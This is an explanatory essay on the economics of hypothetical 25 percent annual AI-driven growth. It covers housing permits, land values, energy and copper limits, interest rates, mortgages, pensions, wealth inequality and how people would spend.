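A rich city today is more like Gangxia than the rice fields of 1980, because thousands of separate owners hold the land and many of them vote. Officials enforce the building code, and millions of farm workers aren't waiting to move in and accept 11 square meters each. Robots could replace Shenzhen's cheap labor, but they couldn't create empty land or make owners willing to give up theirs.

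### How long does a building take?

A typical American house takes eight to ten months to build, and a large apartment building takes about a year and a half to two years. Machines could speed up most of that work. AI could draw up the plans in an afternoon, including the structural calculations that now take engineers weeks. Factories could make whole walls and bathrooms, and robots could assemble them at night if neighbors tolerated the noise. Concrete would still take about four weeks to reach its full strength, but builders don't have to wait that long before adding the next storey. In the early 1980s, workers on a Shenzhen skyscraper completed a storey every three days.

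Developers first have to acquire the land. AI could find suitable plots and draft offers in minutes, but it can't make an owner sell. On a built-up block, a developer may need to buy from six or seven owners, and the last one can hold out for a very high price. Richer developers could offer more, but it would also take more money to persuade owners who had become richer themselves.

Getting permits for a building can take longer than constructing it. In 2023 California's housing department found that projects in San Francisco waited an average of 523 days for planning approval and another 605 days for building permits. Officials spend part of that time checking drawings against rules, which AI could do almost instantly. The rest gives people time to object at hearings, in environmental reviews and in court. AI would also let neighbors file expert-looking objections to every project within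 hours.

Connecting a house to water and power usually takes weeks if the local network has room. If it doesn't, someone has to build substations and power lines, which need their own land and permits. The typical American power plant that opened in 2023 had applied to join the grid almost five years earlier.

San Francisco's two waits add up to 37 months, and 20 months of construction bring the total for an apartment building to 57. Robots that built ten times as fast would cut the total only to 39 months, and at 25 percent annual growth the economy would roughly double during the 37-month wait. In a place that issued permits in a month, the same robots would cut the total time for a house that takes nine months to build from ten months to about two.

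Glaeser and Gyourko think land-use rules are the most natural explanation for America's housing slowdown, though they don't claim to have proved it. The slowdown was largest where these rules are strictest and workers are best educated. A land shortage is a poor explanation for the slowdown in Phoenix, where the typical neighborhood has fewer than 3.5 homes per acre and open country surrounds the city. Building costs rose by about 25 percent in two decades, and the number of people employed in home building fell by more than half after 2004. Robots could lower costs and replace the lost workers, but the slowdown began long before these changes.

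Factories are different, because 25 percent growth would be impossible without them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that a power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, ignoring permits. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. In the paper's example, automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and three quarters of them are used for this. The number of factories then grows by 32 percent a year. If permits added three years to each round, growth would fall to 12 percent. A country growing at 25 percent a year must therefore have found a way to approve industrial buildings quickly.

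MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to force countries to waive permits, since any country that did so would soon have most of the world's industry. This argument is convincing for chip plants but much weaker for apartment blocks. A government that feared falling behind a rival could approve power lines across a desert and still let a suburb refuse a four-storey building. Voters who already own homes might be happy with both decisions.

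### Would land absorb the gains?

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect ordinary homes to lose importance as assets, even if people become nine times richer and homes stay scarce. Cheap houses aren't used to make robots, chips or energy, and billionaires don't want to live in them. Most of their value comes from the building, which ages, or from being close to other people, which Trammell and Patel think will matter less. Land by itself can be so cheap that the price of the median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If homes did lose importance as assets, poorer families would be hurt most, because real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans.

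The opposite view goes back at least to the economist David Ricardo, who argued two centuries ago that landowners would collect much of the gain from economic progress because nobody can make more land. So far he has been mostly wrong. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about 5 percent of world income goes to the owners of natural resources, far less than in the distant past. They think this share would approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories filled the planet, but that this probably won't happen for a long time.

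But even if landowners' share of income stayed at 5 percent, their income would grow as fast as the economy, to 87 times today's level after twenty years. A world average is also a poor guide to cities where the plot costs more than the house on it.

*Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (Hirano and Toda, 2024) tries to explain why land matters so little in production and so much in people's savings. Real estate makes up more than half of household wealth in 27 of the 29 rich countries it covers. In its model, young people save a fixed share of their wages by buying land, which they sell when they are old. The amount of land is fixed, so its price rises in step with wages. Land rents rise more slowly, as long as people can easily replace land with other things, for instance by building upward.

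The model measures this with the elasticity of substitution between land and labor. If it is above 1 and labor's productivity keeps growing faster than land's, land ends up costing more than all its future rents are worth. If the elasticity were 1.5, wages grew by 25 percent a year and land became no more productive, wages and land prices would both be 9.3 times as high after ten years, but rents would be only about 4.4 times as high. People buying land then would be relying on the next generation to be richer still.

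In this model, though, people can save only by buying land. At 25 percent growth they could buy shares in robot factories instead, and higher interest rates would make land even less attractive. The result also depends on wages continuing to rise. If machines did all the work and pay collapsed, young people would have no wages to bid up the price of land. Hirano and Toda's result therefore fits an economy limited by labor much better than a fully automated one.

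Where building rules let builders add floors, expensive land leads to taller buildings, and the same plot houses more people. Where they don't, people can only outbid each other, and most of the extra money they spend on housing goes to those who already own the land. Ricardo's prediction could therefore hold in some cities even if it failed in the rest of the country.

A house can also rise in price while becoming much less important to its owner. Suppose a family earning $60,000 owns a $400,000 home, including $120,000 of land. Ten years later, the family's income has grown as fast as the economy, and robots can put up the same building for half the cost, after inflation.

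| | Value of the home | In years of family income |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $400,000 | 6.7 |
| After ten years, if land rises with incomes | $1.26 million | 2.3 |
| After ten years, if land stays at today's price | $260,000 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the price of the family's house triples but falls to about a third of what it was relative to the family's income. So Trammell and Patel could be right about most homes even if land prices rise a lot. The main exceptions would be homes where land makes up nearly all of the value, including those at the best addresses, which rich people would compete for.

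Living near other people would probably still matter, even though automation may well end the need to live near an office. In a labor-limited economy, people would spend a growing share of their income on restaurants, live music and care from another person, and it helps to live near these. Self-driving cars could make places an hour away feel nearby, because passengers could sleep on the way. Dull suburbs close to one large employer would probably lose their appeal, while lively neighborhoods would keep theirs.

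### Energy and copper

The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Multiplying output by 87 would take 87 times as much energy if nothing became more efficient. In recent decades, energy use per unit of output has fallen by about 1.5 percent a year.

The table shows how much power the world would need after twenty years of 25 percent growth, and the area of solar panels that could supply it. A square meter in a sunny place receives about 250 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, and a panel turns about a fifth of that into electricity.

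| Yearly fall in energy per unit of output | Energy use after 20 years | Area of panels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 times today's | 35 million square kilometers |
| 1.5 percent | 64 times | 26 million |
| 5 percent | 31 times | 12 million |
| 10 percent | 11 times | 4 million |

The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometers. At the historical rate of improvement, the panels would cover nearly three times that area, and solar farms need extra space between rows. Electricity does more useful work than the same amount of energy in coal or oil, so the land needed might be half as much or less.

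Energy use per unit of output would probably fall faster than it has historically. It fell by 1.5 percent a year while the world economy grew by about 3 percent, so total energy use grew about half as fast as output. If that ratio held, energy use would be only about nine times today's level after twenty years. One reason to expect this is that most machines in such an economy would be only a few years old and of the latest design. But robots and data centers use a lot of electricity, while today's growth comes largely from services that use little.

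MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that humanity uses about 0.01 percent of the solar energy reaching Earth, and that the sunlight falling on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times as much energy as people use now. That second figure assumes very strong sun and panels that waste nothing. Ordinary panels would have to cover about a tenth of the oceans to provide that much. After thirty years of growth, with energy efficiency improving at its historical rate, energy use would be over 500 times today's, and the panels would need more space than all the land on Earth.

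Nuclear fusion would save space, but at 64 times today's energy use, the waste heat from non-solar power such as fusion would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide people have put into the air so far.

Copper could run short before sunlight does. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the solar plants for a hundredfold increase would contain about 20 billion tons of copper, three times what geologists think exists in known and undiscovered deposits. They argue that better technology could extract copper from poorer rock or find substitutes, and the earth's crust does contain thousands of times more than anyone would need. Mining it fast enough would be harder. Mines now produce about 23 million tons a year. Even if production grew by 25 percent a year for twenty years, the total would be only about 10 billion tons, and a new mine often takes more than a decade to open.

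Energy and materials therefore don't seem to rule out a decade of 25 percent growth. They could well slow growth in a second decade and would make a third very difficult, unless output came mostly from goods and services that need little of either.

### What a resident would see

If the number of homes grew by 25 percent a year and each took nine months to build, there would be almost one home under construction for every five finished. The number of homes would nearly double in three years. After ten years, a city that only spread outward would be three times as wide, and one that grew within its old limits would need nine floors wherever it now has one. Children would grow up surrounded by construction, and some of the landmarks people used to give directions would be gone a year later.

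Without migration, though, there probably wouldn't be enough people to live in all those homes. A couple might like a house twice as big and a cabin by a lake, but they wouldn't need nine houses. Growth like that would make sense for a few new cities that drew people from elsewhere, as Shenzhen did, but only for a decade or two.

A richer population might tear down and rebuild homes more often. If people replaced a tenth of all homes every year, the average home would be much newer. If each rebuild took nine months, about one home in thirteen would be under construction at any given time. If robots could do it in two months, that would fall to one in sixty, which most residents could tolerate.

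In a city with strict building rules, the street might hardly change, apart from perhaps solar panels on the roofs and a small robot bringing the groceries. The insides of homes would change quickly, because a new kitchen needs far less permission than a new building. A $40,000 kitchen costs a family on $60,000 eight months' income today. If the kitchen's price stayed the same for ten years while the family's income kept up with growth, it would cost less than four weeks' income. Owners already spend so much on renovation that American homes wear out more slowly than they used to, as Glaeser and Gyourko note.

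Most of the new construction would be power lines, solar farms and windowless factories on land where few people live, so residents of such a city would see it mainly when they travelled. Their own street might be dug up for a few weeks to lay a thicker electric cable. A young couple who wanted to live there would find that incomes had risen ninefold but the number of houses had barely grown. They might find a home more easily in a new town two hours away, because it would have no existing residents to object to building.

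## What would happen to saving, borrowing and pensions?

Someone who expects to be nine times richer in ten years has little reason to save today and a good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, many more would want to borrow than to lend, and interest rates would rise until borrowing and lending balanced. At 25 percent growth, the real interest rate could reach 27 percent or more. Payments on a new 30-year mortgage in its present form would then exceed many families' incomes, while people who had borrowed before the boom might hardly notice their payments.

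### Why fast growth raises interest rates

A lender gives up some spending now to have more later. Suppose the lender will consume 25 percent more next year even without making the loan. An extra dollar will then be worth less to them, because people buy what they need most first. If it is worth a fifth less, the lender needs $1.25 back for each dollar lent to break even. Most people also prefer to have things sooner. If this impatience comes to 2 percent a year, the lender needs a little over $1.27.

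Economists write this as

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience and g is the growth of consumption per person. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When θ is 1, doubling what people consume halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and when θ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. With ρ at 2 percent and g at 25 percent, the interest rate is 27 percent if θ is 1 and 52 percent if θ is 2. This is an approximation. The exact yearly formula, 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ, gives 27.5 and 59 percent.

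*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) mentions commonly used values that imply a θ from 0.5 to 5. At 25 percent growth, the interest rate could then be anywhere from 14.5 to 127 percent, so 27 percent is toward the low end.

The interest rate also has to match what borrowers can earn with the money. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of 18 percent growth, investment in machines returns 40 percent a year after wear and tear. The formula gives the same figure when ρ is 4 percent and θ is 2. If the return were lower, people would save less and the economy would grow more slowly.

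The risk of death also raises interest rates, because people who may not be alive next year have less reason to save. A 5 percent yearly chance of human extinction would add about 5 percentage points to ρ. Very high interest rates could therefore mean that investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe.

### When the rule fails

In the formula, g is the growth rate of lenders' consumption. If output grows by 25 percent a year but the gains go into new machines or to a few owners, most people's consumption may not grow at all. Their g would then be zero, and they would be willing to lend at 2 percent.

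Uncertainty lowers the interest rate further. Suppose workers have a nine in ten chance of consuming 25 percent more next year and a one in ten chance of losing half of what they have. Their consumption grows by 17.5 percent on average. But because an extra dollar would be worth so much to them after a loss, they would lend at 11 percent if θ is 1. In Chow and colleagues' formula for uncertain growth, the rate falls by ½θ²v, where v is the variance of consumption growth.

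In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return people get for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In such an economy, a worker would earn almost nothing on a savings account while shareholders grew rich.

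The rule can also fail when everyone gets richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". Ten times as many shirts would make an extra dollar less valuable, but a new drug that added twenty healthy years to life would give people something to save for. Chow and colleagues cite work by Phil Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods can keep extra money valuable however rich people become. They also acknowledge that rates might not rise if people cared only about having more than their neighbors.

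### Interest rates and growth so far

Economists have disagreed about whether faster growth goes with higher interest rates. Many earlier studies found a weak link or none. Chow and colleagues think these weak results are partly a measurement problem, because a real interest rate depends on the inflation people expect, which researchers usually estimated from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, American prices had risen 3.7 percent over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected inflation of only 2.7 percent over the next.

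Chow and colleagues avoided the guesswork by using government bonds whose payments rise with prices. The American data go back to 1999 and the British data to 1985. For a sample of 89 countries, they used professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years, and subtracted an allowance for the risk that a government wouldn't repay.

Real interest rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and they tended to rise when those forecasts rose. High rates also came before faster actual growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Bursts of valuable new patents help test whether growth expectations cause high rates, because these bursts raise expected growth for reasons that have little to do with central banks. Rates rose after them as well.

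This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but much weaker evidence for a rate of 27 percent, because no country's forecasters have ever expected a decade of 25 percent growth. The decades in the long-term comparisons also overlap, so there are fewer independent cases than data points.

### Saving for a share of the machines

People who expected machines to take their jobs might save more beforehand, even if they also expected fast growth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI one day replaces all human labor and growth jumps to 30 percent a year. After that, the income that used to be wages goes to households in proportion to the capital they own. Interest rates settle at about 35 percent.

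The effects begin years earlier. Households know that every dollar of capital will entitle them to a share of the money that used to go to wages, so they rush to accumulate capital. A loan gives no such claim, so lenders demand a high interest rate to compensate.

| Beliefs about when AI arrives | One-year interest rate if shares don't depend on wealth | One-year interest rate if shares depend on wealth |
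|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's forecast | 3.1 percent | 9.9 percent |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | 3.1 percent | 16.3 percent |

Nobody in the model gains from the rush to save. All households are alike and save equally, so each ends up with the same share it would have had anyway, after years of consuming less. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which people's individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

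The model's households start by saving about 80 percent of output, a rate Maresca himself calls extreme. People with rent to pay couldn't do that, and most don't expect AI to replace them soon. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labor, so one household's gain must be another's loss, whereas in reality people could build more of it. Still, a worker who buys technology shares because they fear for their job has the same basic motive.

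### What bond markets show

In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded on March 31, 2026, Halperin put the 30-year US real interest rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but well within the historical range. He thinks this shows that investors don't expect 30 percent growth with any confidence in the next few decades, though he adds that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in bond prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish acknowledged in their original essay that markets might instead be wrong about how soon advanced AI will arrive.

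However, bond yields are a poor guide to small chances of explosive growth. If lenders thought there was a 10 percent chance that in 30 years they would be dead, or so rich that repayment would mean almost nothing to them, they would pay about 10 percent less for a 30-year bond. That would raise its yield by only about a third of a percentage point. A 50 percent chance would add about 2.4 points. A yield of 2.75 percent is therefore hard to reconcile with confidence in explosive growth, but it is compatible with a one in ten chance.

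Yields have also moved in an unexpected direction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and yields barely moved around the other 13.

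Under the simple rule, each release would have lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over all 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.5 points. It would be very strange if good news about AI had made investors that much gloomier about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations.

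One explanation, from Maresca, is that AI makes the people who buy safe bonds more worried about their own future. Another, from Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), is that AI shifts income to capital owners, who save more of it, and this saving pushes interest rates down. The investment firm PIMCO adds that faster growth would raise tax revenue, making government debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around most of the releases, which counts somewhat against PIMCO's explanation.

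Low yields could mean that investors expect slow growth, or fast growth from which most people gain little. Yields would probably be higher if investors were confident that nearly everyone's consumption would soon grow by 25 percent a year.

### Three households

Suppose the economy grows 25 percent a year for ten years, average income rises from $60,000 to $559,000, and the central bank keeps average prices steady. One household has $60,000 invested at 27 percent a year. Another pays $18,000 a year on a $250,000 mortgage at a fixed 6 percent. A third lives on a $60,000 pension that rises only with prices.

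| Household | Today | Ten years later | Share of average income, today and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | $60,000 in savings | $655,000 | 100 percent, then 117 percent |
| Borrower | $18,000 a year in payments | $18,000 | 30 percent, then 3 percent |
| Retiree | $60,000 a year in pension | $60,000 | 100 percent, then 11 percent |

After ten years, the saver has 10.9 times as much money, but average income has grown 9.3-fold. Relative to average income, the savings have gained 17 percent, slightly less than the 21 percent they would gain from 4 percent interest in an economy growing at 2 percent. Taxes could easily wipe out this gain. If the government took a quarter of the interest each year, the savings would grow only 6.3-fold, less than average income.

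The borrowing family does very well as long as its pay keeps up with output. If its pay stayed at $60,000, the mortgage would still take 30 percent of its income. If its pay fell by about two thirds, as in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, the mortgage would take more than four fifths of its income.

A fixed debt shrinks relative to income only if money wages rise. In the Mercatus interview, the host describes economist George Selgin's argument for letting prices fall when productivity rises, while money incomes stay steady. Under that policy, the family could buy nine times as much with the same $60,000, but its mortgage would still take $18,000.

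The borrower's gain would come at the bank's expense. Once new loans paid 27 percent, an old mortgage paying $18,000 a year would be worth only about $67,000 to an investor, little more than a quarter of what the bank lent. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after interest rates had risen by less than five percentage points. A jump to 27 percent would ruin many banks with old fixed-rate loans, and savers would have to rely on governments to protect their deposits. Families would also hesitate to move house, because they would have to replace a 6 percent loan with one at 27 percent.

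The retiree can buy the same things as before but ends up with about a ninth of the average income. How much that hurts depends on what the retiree needs, since home care by a person would have risen in price with wages, while appliances would have become cheaper.

People who retired after interest rates rose would have much better choices. At an interest rate of 27 percent, $100,000 would buy a fixed pension of about $27,000 a year for 20 years, compared with about $6,000 a year at today's rates. The same money could instead buy a pension that started at about $6,000 a year and rose by 25 percent a year with average income, overtaking the fixed pension after about seven years. People who had already accepted a price-linked pension for life would be in trouble.

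### New mortgages, student loans and public debt

A family earning $60,000 a year couldn't afford a standard 30-year mortgage of $250,000 at 27 percent interest, because the equal payments would come to more than $67,000 a year.

A lender could instead let the payments rise by 25 percent a year along with pay. The payments would then take about 18 percent of the family's income throughout, which is quite affordable. But for most of the term they wouldn't cover the interest, so the debt would grow from $250,000 to about $1.7 million after ten years. The family's income would grow faster, so the debt would still fall from about four years' pay to three.

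Such a loan would be dangerous if pay stopped rising. If pay stalled at $117,000 after three years, the family would owe about $450,000, and the interest would be $121,000 a year, more than its pay. Sensible lenders would probably want a share of the house's future value instead, or payments that depended on what the family actually earned. Families who couldn't get either would have to rent, or buy a home outright.

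Student loans would be hard to repay if pay didn't rise with the economy. Someone who borrowed $20,000 at the start of each year of a four-year degree would owe $151,000 at the end. That would be about a year's average pay if pay had kept up with growth, but two and a half years' pay if it hadn't risen. Interest would add $41,000 a year. Australia and England already tie student loan repayments to income, which would protect graduates whose jobs disappeared but leave the government with the loss.

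Governments' existing fixed-rate debt would shrink relative to the economy. US federal debt is about as large as a year's GDP, and with no new borrowing it would fall to 11 percent of GDP after ten years. But roughly a third of it comes due within a year, and the Treasury would have to refinance that part at the new, higher interest rate. Once the Treasury had refinanced all the debt, interest would cost up to 27 percent of GDP a year, more than the federal government collects in taxes.

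The Treasury could borrow to pay that interest. The debt would then grow by 27 percent a year while the economy grew by 25 percent, so it would rise only from 100 to 117 percent of GDP over a decade. This would work as long as lenders believed in the growth. If they stopped, the government would owe an enormous amount of interest without the growth it needed to pay it.

Public finances would be far easier to manage if safe rates stayed near zero while the economy grew by 11 percent, as in Maresca's later model. The same debt would fall to 35 percent of GDP in ten years even if the government repaid none of it. The government could also borrow cheaply, buy shares that earned over 20 percent and give the profits to citizens, although taxpayers would bear the losses if the shares crashed.

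### Is it still worth saving for retirement?

Elon Musk has advised people not to worry about saving for retirement, because he expects AI and robots to make it irrelevant within ten or twenty years. If everyone will be ten times richer by then, giving up a holiday now to have slightly more money later does seem hardly worthwhile. People who reason this way save less, which pushes up interest rates.

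The advice depends on rapid growth arriving and on ordinary people getting a share of it. The table shows what $50,000 invested today would be worth after ten years if growth stayed at 2 percent, if rapid growth arrived and ordinary people shared in it, and if rapid growth arrived but pay fell.

| What happens | Value of the savings | In years of average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent growth, savings earn 5 percent | $81,000 | 1.1 |
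| 25 percent growth, pay keeps up, savings earn 27 percent | $546,000 | 1.0 |
| 25 percent growth, pay falls by two thirds, savings earn 27 percent | $546,000 | 27 |

In the middle row, the saver didn't need the money and would probably have enjoyed it more ten years earlier. In the top row, the money pays for part of an ordinary retirement, and in the bottom row it could decide whether a family lives comfortably. Someone who follows Musk's advice is betting on the middle row, the only one in which savings hardly matter. That looks like a bad bet for most people, because saving too much would do them little harm, while saving too little could do them a great deal.

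Government payments might eventually replace savings, since even a payment of 1.2 percent of GDP, like Guyana's, would grow into a large sum. But after ten years it would be worth only 11 percent of today's output per person. Savings would matter most after wages fell but before even a small share of output was enough to live on. People in their fifties would need savings most, because they might lose their jobs before they had a pension.

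People's choice of assets would matter at least as much as the amount they save. If the rate on 30-year inflation-linked bonds rose from 2.75 to 27 percent, existing bonds would lose about 90 percent of their market value. If safe interest rates stayed near zero after inflation, the money in a savings account would buy about the same goods in ten years as today. The reason to save would therefore mostly be to own part of the companies whose machines take over the work.

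*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote except for its preface, treats AI shares as insurance against being displaced by AI. The shares should pay most when their owners' jobs are worth least, so people will pay a high price for them. But the insurance is incomplete, because most investors can't buy privately held AI capital. Chow and colleagues also warn that share prices might not rise. Profits would grow faster, but with interest rates at 27 percent, investors would pay much less today for profits ten years away.

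Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of the world's future wealth to accumulate capital as early as possible, invest in private AI firms and take unusual risks, even though people who do this will "probably go bust". This makes sense only for somebody who cares about their rank among the rich. A person who mainly wants a secure old age would do better with a broad share fund and some cash.

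### Who would own the machines?

Many people have nothing to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the poorest half own 1 percent. If income came mainly from shares, it would be far more unequal than it is now.

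Thomas Piketty, a French economist, argued in a 2013 book that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was mostly wrong about the past, because there were too few workers to use extra machines, so the machines earned less and wages rose. Piketty's argument starts to hold once machines no longer need workers, because owners can then keep adding machines without reducing what each one earns.

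High returns would make differences in saving matter much more. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one spends a tenth of its investment income while the other spends half, the thriftier family will be about one and a half times as rich after twenty years at a return of 5 percent. At 27 percent, it will be six times as rich.

Richer families may also earn higher returns. New companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel expect this rise to continue. They attribute it largely to the growing importance of ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to value. As wealth became more concentrated, companies would have less reason to sell shares to the public, because ordinary savers would have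 little money to invest. AI might help small investors by making private companies easier to value.

Inheritance would also become more important. Today a young person without money can catch up with older people by saving from their wages. Without wages, children would have only what their parents or the government gave them, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to make more use of trusts that stop their heirs from spending too much. Poor countries would also lose their way of catching up with rich ones, since cheap labor would no longer attract investment.

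Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is about 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits. Trammell and Patel suggest it might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved the same share and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

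Their main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital that takes a larger share from larger fortunes, with heavy taxes on big inheritances and grants for people who inherit little. Countries would have to agree on it, because machines can go almost anywhere once they don't need local workers. An investor with equal amounts in two countries could put all new investment in the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years at a 5 percent return, or less than two years at 27 percent.

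Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying such a tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax, and the government takes half of what capital earns. They will invest only in machines that earn at least 10 percent before tax. Nobody builds the machines that would have earned 7 percent, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. An agreement between countries would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but it couldn't stop them from spending it instead of saving.

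This objection is serious in a labor-limited economy, where wages depend on how much capital people have to work with. It is much weaker once machines do everything, because hardly any wages are left to lose. A capital tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel admit. But if it cut growth from 25 to 20 percent and raised a tenth of output, annual revenue after ten years would equal 62 percent of everything the country produces today, enough to give everybody a decent income.

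A tax on consumption might do less damage. In a note added to the essay, Trammell and Patel say that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in a fully automated economy. It would let people without capital live well but wouldn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated, so the choice between the two taxes depends partly on whether concentrated ownership is itself a problem.

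Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, would happily live with a thousand times his present wealth and no aging, even if other people owned galaxies. He worries more that the very rich would turn their money into political power, and he agrees that people with neither capital nor useful labor would need help to survive. A very small tax could pay for that help if someone could still collect it.

Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but doubts the assumptions, especially that people would go on owning and controlling the machines. If the law let AI systems own property, he expects they would invest better than people and eventually hold nearly all the capital. If it didn't, whoever controlled the most powerful systems might have no reason to respect other people's shares. A new government can cancel property rights quickly, as Russia's did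 after 1917.

The possibility that property rights collapse weakens the case for relying on savings, but it doesn't make spending everything now much wiser. A family with $50,000 in shares would lose them in such a collapse, though it would probably face more serious problems by then. If the law still protected its shares, the family would be very glad to have them.

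## Would people feel richer, and what would confer status?

How rich someone feels depends on what they own, what they had a few years ago, and what other people have now. At 25 percent growth, these comparisons would change quickly, and small differences in timing would matter a lot.

### When a few years' delay costs most of an income

Suppose two people have the same career, but one gets every raise later. The table shows that person's income as a share of the other's.

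| Delay | At 2 percent growth | At 25 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98 percent | 80 percent |
| 5 years | 91 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 years | 82 percent | 11 percent |

A long illness could leave someone a year behind, and a whole region could fall five years behind if its government was slow to license robots. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in income at today's growth rates, but at 25 percent, people five years behind would have about a third of their counterparts' income.

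A worker who started with an average income, and whose income grew by 2 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 25 percent, would have 13 percent of the average income after ten years. That worker could still buy about a fifth more than before, at average prices.

Gaps between rich and poor would shrink, though, if measured in time. A household on half the average income needs 35 years of 2 percent growth to reach what the average household has today, but only three years at 25 percent. A politician could promise poor families that they would live like today's average family by the next election. Even if the promise came true, those families would still have half the average income, because the average would have risen too.

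Each generation would be far richer than the last. Harford writes that at 20 percent growth, children born when their parents were 30 would grow up to be "about 500 times richer" than them. That figure rounds growth up to three doublings a decade, which would take 23 percent a year. At 20 percent, the economy would be 237 times as large by the time the child turned 30. If incomes kept pace and average prices stayed the same, a year's income that the parent had saved in cash when the child was born would then equal a day and a half of the child's income.

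At 25 percent growth, even siblings would have different childhoods. A child born five years after a brother or sister would reach each age in a household three times as rich, and would start work at three times the pay if wages kept up with output.

### Today's rich as a guide

Some households already have ten or a hundred times an ordinary income, and their spending gives some idea of what everyone else might buy. A family on $600,000 a year typically has a bigger house in a better district, eats out often, travels comfortably and pays a cleaner. A family on $6 million may have several homes and a full-time staff. According to *What will be scarce?*, the economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services. The essay adds that billionaires buy handmade clothes and art by named artists, and spend a surprising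 amount of time trying to get people to listen to their opinions.

Manufactured goods that only the rich could afford have often become common later. The first handheld mobile phone cost about $4,000 in 1984, and only well-paid people had one. Growth could spread large kitchens and comfortable cars in the same way.

Household staff would be harder to provide for everyone. A household with an income of $6 million could pay five people $60,000 each with a twentieth of that income. But the United States has only about 1.3 workers per household, so if every household wanted five staff, the country would need nearly four times as many workers as it has for that work alone. In a labor-limited economy, pay would rise until most households decided against hiring staff. Robots could do the cooking and driving, but they would not satisfy people who want a human butler. Most households would also still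 lack the best view in town, because rich families have it today only by outbidding everyone else.

Today's rich also can't buy what nobody has invented. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic would probably cure now. For the same reason, as Phil Trammell told Imas, the spending of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would be a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money in 2026. Today's millionaires are therefore a fair guide, at least for goods, to how people would spend in the first ten years of 25 percent growth, but probably a bad guide to how they would spend in the thirtieth year.

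### Only so many waking hours

Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 5,840 hours a year, so if they spend $60,000 a year, they spend about $10 per waking hour. If that spending grew 25 percent a year, it would reach about $96 per waking hour after ten years and about $8,300 after thirty. It is unclear what a person could spend $8,300 an hour on.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1965 that people combine goods with their own time to produce what they really want. A trip to the cinema takes a $15 ticket and three hours, so its full cost is $105 for someone who could earn $30 an hour. If their pay rose 9.3-fold and the ticket stayed at $15, time would make up 98 percent of the cost. They would pay several times as much for a better seat or a shorter queue, but they wouldn't go to the cinema nine times as often.

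Staffan Linder, a Swedish economist, concluded in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970) that growth would make people feel rushed. They would own many things they seldom used, and neglect pleasures that take a lot of time and little money. Daniel Hamermesh and Jungmin Lee found some evidence for this in surveys from Australia, Germany, South Korea and the United States. Higher earners were more likely to feel short of time, even when they did the same number of hours of paid work and housework.

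Full automation would relieve much of this pressure. A full-time worker who stopped working would gain about 1,800 hours a year, and robots that did the housework might free another 700. After that, money could only make each hour better or pay for things that take none of the owner's time, such as a larger house, an art collection or gifts to other people.

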